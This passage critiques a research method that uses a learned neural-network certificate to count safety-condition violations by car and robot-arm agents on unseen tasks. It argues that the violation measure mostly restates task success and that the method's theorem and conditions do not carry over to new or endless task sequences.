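The researchers trained a neural network to approximate a certificate, using demonstrations of the first few tasks. They then ran various agents on later tasks and counted the states that violated any of the conditions. After a collision, every remaining step counted as a violation. The car environments had 5 training tasks and 15 unseen ones, and the experiments with two kinds of robot arm had 4 training tasks and 6 unseen ones. In all the experiments, agents with lower violation rates solved more of the unseen tasks. In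 environments with obstacles, some runs had violation rates over 90%.

Part of this agreement comes from how the method counts violations. A car that crashes at step 10 of 100 automatically gets about 90% violations, and it also fails the task. The measure can also penalise a good agent, since a safe detour that no demonstration took might make the number rise for a few steps. The agent has to attempt the unseen tasks anyway, so its success or failure is already known, and the measure adds only where along the route its progress stopped.

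The theorem covers only the demonstrations, which include none of the test tasks, so it does not apply to those tasks. A trained network may not satisfy the four conditions exactly even on its training data.

The conditions also make it hard for one certificate to cover an endless sequence of tasks. Suppose the number starts at 10, each task takes 20 steps and ε is always 0.02. Each task then lowers the number by more than 0.4, so it is negative by the end of the 25th task, however well the agent drives. The definition avoids this by allowing ε to shrink from task to task, but a neural network would then have to represent ever smaller differences correctly on tasks it had no training data for.
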